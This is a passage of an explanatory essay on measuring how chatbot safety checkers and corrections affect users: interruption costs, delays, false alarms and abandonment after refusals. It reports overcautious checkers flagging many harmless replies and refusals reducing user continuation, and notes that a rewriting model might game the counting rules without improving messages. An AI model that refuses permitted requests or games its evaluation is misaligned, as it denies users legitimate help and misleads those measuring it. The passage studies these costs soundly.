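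Averages also hide differences between users. Oh and colleagues report that 14 of the 23 participants in the Jarvis meetings thought the amount of intervention was about right, five thought it was too much and four too little. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey in which some people didn't mind phone interruptions at work and others found them seriously disruptive. One solution is to let users set r themselves. In *Coordinates* (2013), people put a dollar value on being interrupted in different situations, and the software used these values to estimate the cost of contacting them at a given time. Users can't set h this way, because they don't know which replies are dangerous.

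Multiplying an average a by an average h can give the wrong expected harm if the two are related. Suppose the 30% of users who act quickly are also in the most pain and take the most tablets, so that their average harm is 200 while the overall average is still 100. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 200 = 60 instead of 30, and the threshold for holding the reply rises from 19 seconds to 37.

The comparison also treats the tenth correction like the first. People may get more annoyed with each correction, which raises r, or stop reading them, which makes each one less useful. In tests with *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for studying how people adjust their trust in AI, a warning that appeared at every detected problem had almost no observable effect by itself. The researchers didn't assign their other prompts at random, so the tests can't show that repetition was the reason.

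Horvitz and colleagues suggest combining messages to limit repeated interruptions. If two corrections are each worth 1.5 minutes to the user and an interruption takes away 2, neither justifies interrupting alone. Together they are worth 3 minutes, which justifies an interruption that takes away 2.5. The software should also keep a record of what it has already corrected. Of Jarvis's 164 planned interventions, 11 repeated one it had already made or planned. Training can discourage interruptions too. *When2Speak* (2026) trains models to join group conversations and includes an extra penalty in the reward for every needless interruption, so that the models don't learn to speak whenever they are unsure.

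Human review also takes up the reviewer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts this time separately from the interruption, the delay and the computing. A reviewer may also be too busy to answer, and *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that the best strategy changes when waiting for a person itself causes problems. A company that holds replies for human review therefore needs a time limit and a plan for what the user gets if no reviewer answers in time.

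### What to measure in a live service

To replace the invented numbers, a company has to observe its own users.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per conversation | Have people judge all the interventions in a random sample of conversations | A rate per message doesn't show how alarms cluster |
| Text exposed before a stop | Count the words on the screen when the text stops | The checker's decision comes earlier than the stop |
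| Delay in turns | Count the user's messages between the error and the visible correction | Corrections that never arrive drop out of the average |
| Abandonment | Compare how many users leave with and without the intervention | Satisfied users leave too |
| Repeat contact | Count users who return with the same problem | Some give up or go elsewhere |
| Noticed corrections | Ask a sample of users what the chatbot corrected | A click on "OK" doesn't prove that anyone read the text |

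*PGuard* caught 86.3% of the unsafe replies it detected before more than a tenth of the text had appeared. This figure excludes the replies it missed, so it doesn't measure users' total exposure to unsafe text. Checkers can also stop a reply too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared where checkers stopped 300 replies with where people had marked the first unsafe text. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop before that point, perhaps because they reacted to suspicious words. NExT-Guard's own checker stopped closer to the human marks, but it can still raise many false alarms. In *PGuard*'s comparison, it wrongly flagged an average of 44% of harmless replies on two test sets designed to detect excessive caution.

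Delays are also easy to understate. Jarvis never spoke 30 of its 164 planned interventions. Later interventions replaced 13, nine expired while Jarvis waited for permission, and connection problems or a move to the next part of the session prevented the other eight. The company should report such cases separately, because a correction that never arrives is worse for the user than a late one.

To find out whether an intervention drives people away, the company needs a fair comparison. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found one for refusals in existing chat logs. Because replies vary at random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Kireyev took near-identical opening requests and compared how many users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request.

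The study covered 15 models and produced 13 precise estimates, each for one model in one collection of chats. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev concludes that the size of the drop depends on the service and its users, so a company can't look it up in a general ranking of models.

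These estimates cover only the first reply and mostly older models. They may also understate the harm, because some people who got an answer left because they were satisfied, which makes the difference smaller. Users who stay aren't necessarily happy. In the one case where refusals seemed to increase further messages, Kireyev suspects that persistent users were retrying the request, although the increase could be due to chance.

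Kireyev used logs because an experiment on refusals would require the company to answer risky requests on purpose. Delays and low-stakes corrections don't have this problem, so a company can assign them at random. It should randomize by user rather than by message, since an interruption can affect the rest of a conversation.

A live test also needs more than one measure. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test in which 2,674 users of a support assistant got either the old version or a new one. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%. A company that counted only the offers would have wrongly concluded that far fewer people needed human help.

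Whether users notice an intervention is the hardest thing to observe. In the *CRiDiT* tests, participants' trust did not change on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system's performance got worse. A company could record whether a correction was on the screen and for how long, then ask a random sample of users what had changed. It should also ask some users who got no correction, to find out how many people guess.

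### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Accuracy on a fixed test set measures how often a checker's verdicts match the labels. It can't measure w, a or r, because nobody is waiting for the test replies, acting on them or losing their place when a correction arrives. The recorded conversations also stay the same whatever the checker does, whereas a real user might rephrase the question, argue or leave.

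False-alarm rates don't transfer well from one dataset to another. One version of PGuard flagged 0.21% of the Alpaca replies but 4.43% of the replies in WildChat's real conversations, although the researchers treated both sets as harmless. Some of the WildChat replies may have deserved a flag, but a company that planned for the first rate could still face about 20 times as many interventions as it expected.

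### Comparing a message before and after a change

Averaging over whole conversations can hide small improvements, so it helps to compare each message with its replacement. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) did this with simulated users in *ToolTurns*. Their benchmark tests how well models use online services to answer a series of requests from another model that plays the user. A checker looks for flaws in the simulated user's messages, such as repetition or ignoring what the assistant has said, and a fixer rewrites the faulty ones.

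The fixer rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages. The researchers kept the earlier conversation the same and used fixed rules to count the defects in each message before and after the rewrite. By this count, 167 messages improved, 37 got worse and 332 did not change. Total defects fell from 335 to 197. Scores for whole dialogues rose only from 0.862 to 0.871 in a comparison of separate runs.

Pairing helps because both versions share the same subject, history and simulated user. If the rules miss the same number of defects in each, the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the fixer learns to avoid what the rules count without improving the message, which is a risk here because the rules overlapped with the checker's own.

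Gholami and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge 120 pairs without telling them which version was the rewrite. They preferred the rewrite in 76 pairs (63%). Rewrites were preferred about three-quarters of the time when the original had ignored the conversation. But when the checker had flagged the original as wordy, people preferred the original in 14 of 19 cases, probably because the fixer had cut something useful.

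A chatbot company could use the same method on replies. Reviewers would see each conversation with the original and corrected replies in random order, and the company would break down the results by the reason for the correction. The company would learn whether the corrected replies were better, but not whether they were worth interrupting users for.

### Counting help that comes late

A score also depends on how late an intervention can be and still count. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 set-ups of AI assistants that watch live video and have to speak up when someone needs help. The 400 videos contain 555 moments that call for help, each with its own time limit, and 110 of the videos require silence throughout. In another video, an assistant had to report that a lift door had opened, and did so correctly but 2.4 seconds after the limit.

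The researchers then rescored the same recorded replies with later deadlines. Allowing ten extra seconds raised the share of moments handled correctly by 0.36 to 5.95 percentage points, depending on the assistant. The assistant that gained most went from 12.6% to 18.6%, and none reached 24%. At least 93% of the missed moments were still missed, so most failures came from silence or wrong answers, which faster delivery alone would not have fixed.

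A company can rescore its corrections in the same way, for example by counting those that arrive within ten seconds, before the user's next message and within an hour. If the score rises sharply with a later deadline, the checker is finding the errors but too slowly, whereas if it hardly rises, the checker is missing them. The deadline should still reflect when help is useful, so a correction that arrives after the user has taken the last tablet shouldn't count as a success even if it meets a generous deadline.

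Hong and colleagues also show why needless interventions should be reported alongside a model's score. Reminding Google's Gemini 3.8 Live of its task every five seconds raised its share of correct, timely interventions from 3.4% to 20.5%, but it also raised the number of unwanted remarks from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute when the model should have stayed silent.

Neither benchmark measures real users' experience. The users in ToolTurns were language models, and the videos in Omni-Life were recorded or generated, so nobody in them could benefit from a warning or tire of the remarks. To estimate a and r, a company would have to test corrections on people. It could randomly correct minor errors either at once or in the next reply, then compare how many users acted on the error, how many noticed the correction and how many went back to what they were doing.
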